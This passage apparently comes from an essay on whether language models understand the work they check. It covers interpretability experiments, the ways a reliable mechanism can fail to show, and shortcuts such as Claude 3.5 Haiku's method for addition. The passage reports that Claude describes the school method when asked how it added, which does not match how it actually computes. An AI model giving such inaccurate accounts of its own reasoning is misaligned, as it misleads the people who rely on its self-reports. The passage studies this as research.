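Researchers can also test whether a model uses what it represents. When they changed the Othello model's internal record of the board, the model chose moves that were legal on the altered board. A similar experiment could test a model that checks the drug trial. If the model was deriving the number of patients, it should start to reject 204 when researchers change its internal representation of the dropout rate from 15% to 10%.

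Queloz and Beckmann describe several ways in which a model can contain a reliable mechanism and still give a wrong answer:

| Problem | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dormancy | The mechanism stays inactive | Some of Llama 3's arithmetic methods respond only to certain ranges of numbers |
| Misrecruitment | The mechanism is active but the model applies it wrongly | A model trained on taxi routes has an accurate map of Manhattan but loses its place on detours |
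| Interference | Less reliable mechanisms outweigh it | A model judges a logical argument partly by whether its statements sound plausible |
| Too little computation | The model has to answer before it can finish | A model has no room to write out its reasoning |

Interference from unreliable mechanisms can almost completely hide a model's ability to do a task. In one study, a model kept failing to balance brackets because its unreliable mechanisms outweighed its reliable ones. Strengthening the reliable mechanisms raised its accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%. Testing only the model's original answers would have suggested that it couldn't do the task.

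Success can be equally misleading. Another model accurately classified film reviews as positive or negative, but it relied partly on the names of actors who often appeared in good or bad reviews. Replacing a name often reversed the classification. Similarly, the hidden self-correction described in the last section may only mean that the model redid a sum without detecting the mistake.

Finding a shortcut inside a model doesn't prove that it lacks understanding. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by estimating that the answer is near 92 and separately working out that it ends in 5, which together give 95. The last digit would be enough to reject 94, but rejecting 85 requires the estimate. Neither method is reliable alone, but they work well together. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the method taught in schools, so its explanation is poor evidence of how it calculates.

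Finding one mechanism inside a model doesn't rule out others, since a model may have several ways to do the same task. Researchers also need an independent standard for deciding which mechanisms count as understanding, and Searle would reject any standard that a program could meet just by running. Nobody has yet traced the mechanisms in enough detail to apply such a standard to leading models that check whole papers.

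### Is following a rule enough?

A pupil who has learned long multiplication can show that 7,000 × 60 isn't 42,000 without knowing why the method works. Whether the pupil understands multiplication depends on what understanding requires.

Rancourt (2016), in *Understanding and Its Role in Inquiry*, argues that understanding a subject means being able to extract the relevant information and use it to answer questions about that subject. This definition doesn't seem to require a single principle that connects everything. A model with many separate methods could understand arithmetic in this sense if the methods together let it answer questions about arithmetic.

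Beckmann and Queloz set a higher standard for trusting a system. They think people can override shortcuts and look for a few principles that explain many facts, while models use a "motley mix" of good and bad mechanisms. A model may contain a sound method, but its users can't be sure that this method will produce the next answer.

For routine calculations, the difference may matter little in practice, because a good rule covers every case. It matters more for flaws that no rule covers, such as the one in the nursing-home trial. Detecting such flaws in many unfamiliar studies would be better evidence of connected understanding than detecting wrong sums.

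### Understanding by degree and domain

People can understand some parts of a subject better than others. A doctor may know how a drug works but not how to analyse a trial of it. There is no reason to expect a model to understand either everything it checks or nothing.

Queloz and Beckmann separate three aspects of a model's understanding: depth, hold and scope. Depth is how accurate and general the underlying mechanisms are. Hold is how reliably the model uses those mechanisms correctly and lets them determine its answer. Scope is the range of cases and conditions in which it does so, including whether it can write out its reasoning.

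A model with a deep understanding but a weak hold on it can make as many mistakes as one with a shallow understanding and a firm hold. Queloz and Beckmann think the two are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone, but varying the conditions can help. Opus 5 missed impossible beams when asked for a full answer but caught all the new ones when asked directly, which suggests a weak hold. If it had missed them under both conditions and also couldn't calculate the limit, shallow understanding would have been more likely.

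In Okumura's business scenarios, described in the section on causal reasoning, the models found causal problems when asked about them but rarely raised them when giving advice, which suggests a similar weakness. The scenarios were short and the flaws were well known, so much of the models' success may come from retrieval. With the paired reports proposed in that section, a tester could measure depth by asking directly whether each conclusion is right, and hold by counting the objections a model raises unprompted.
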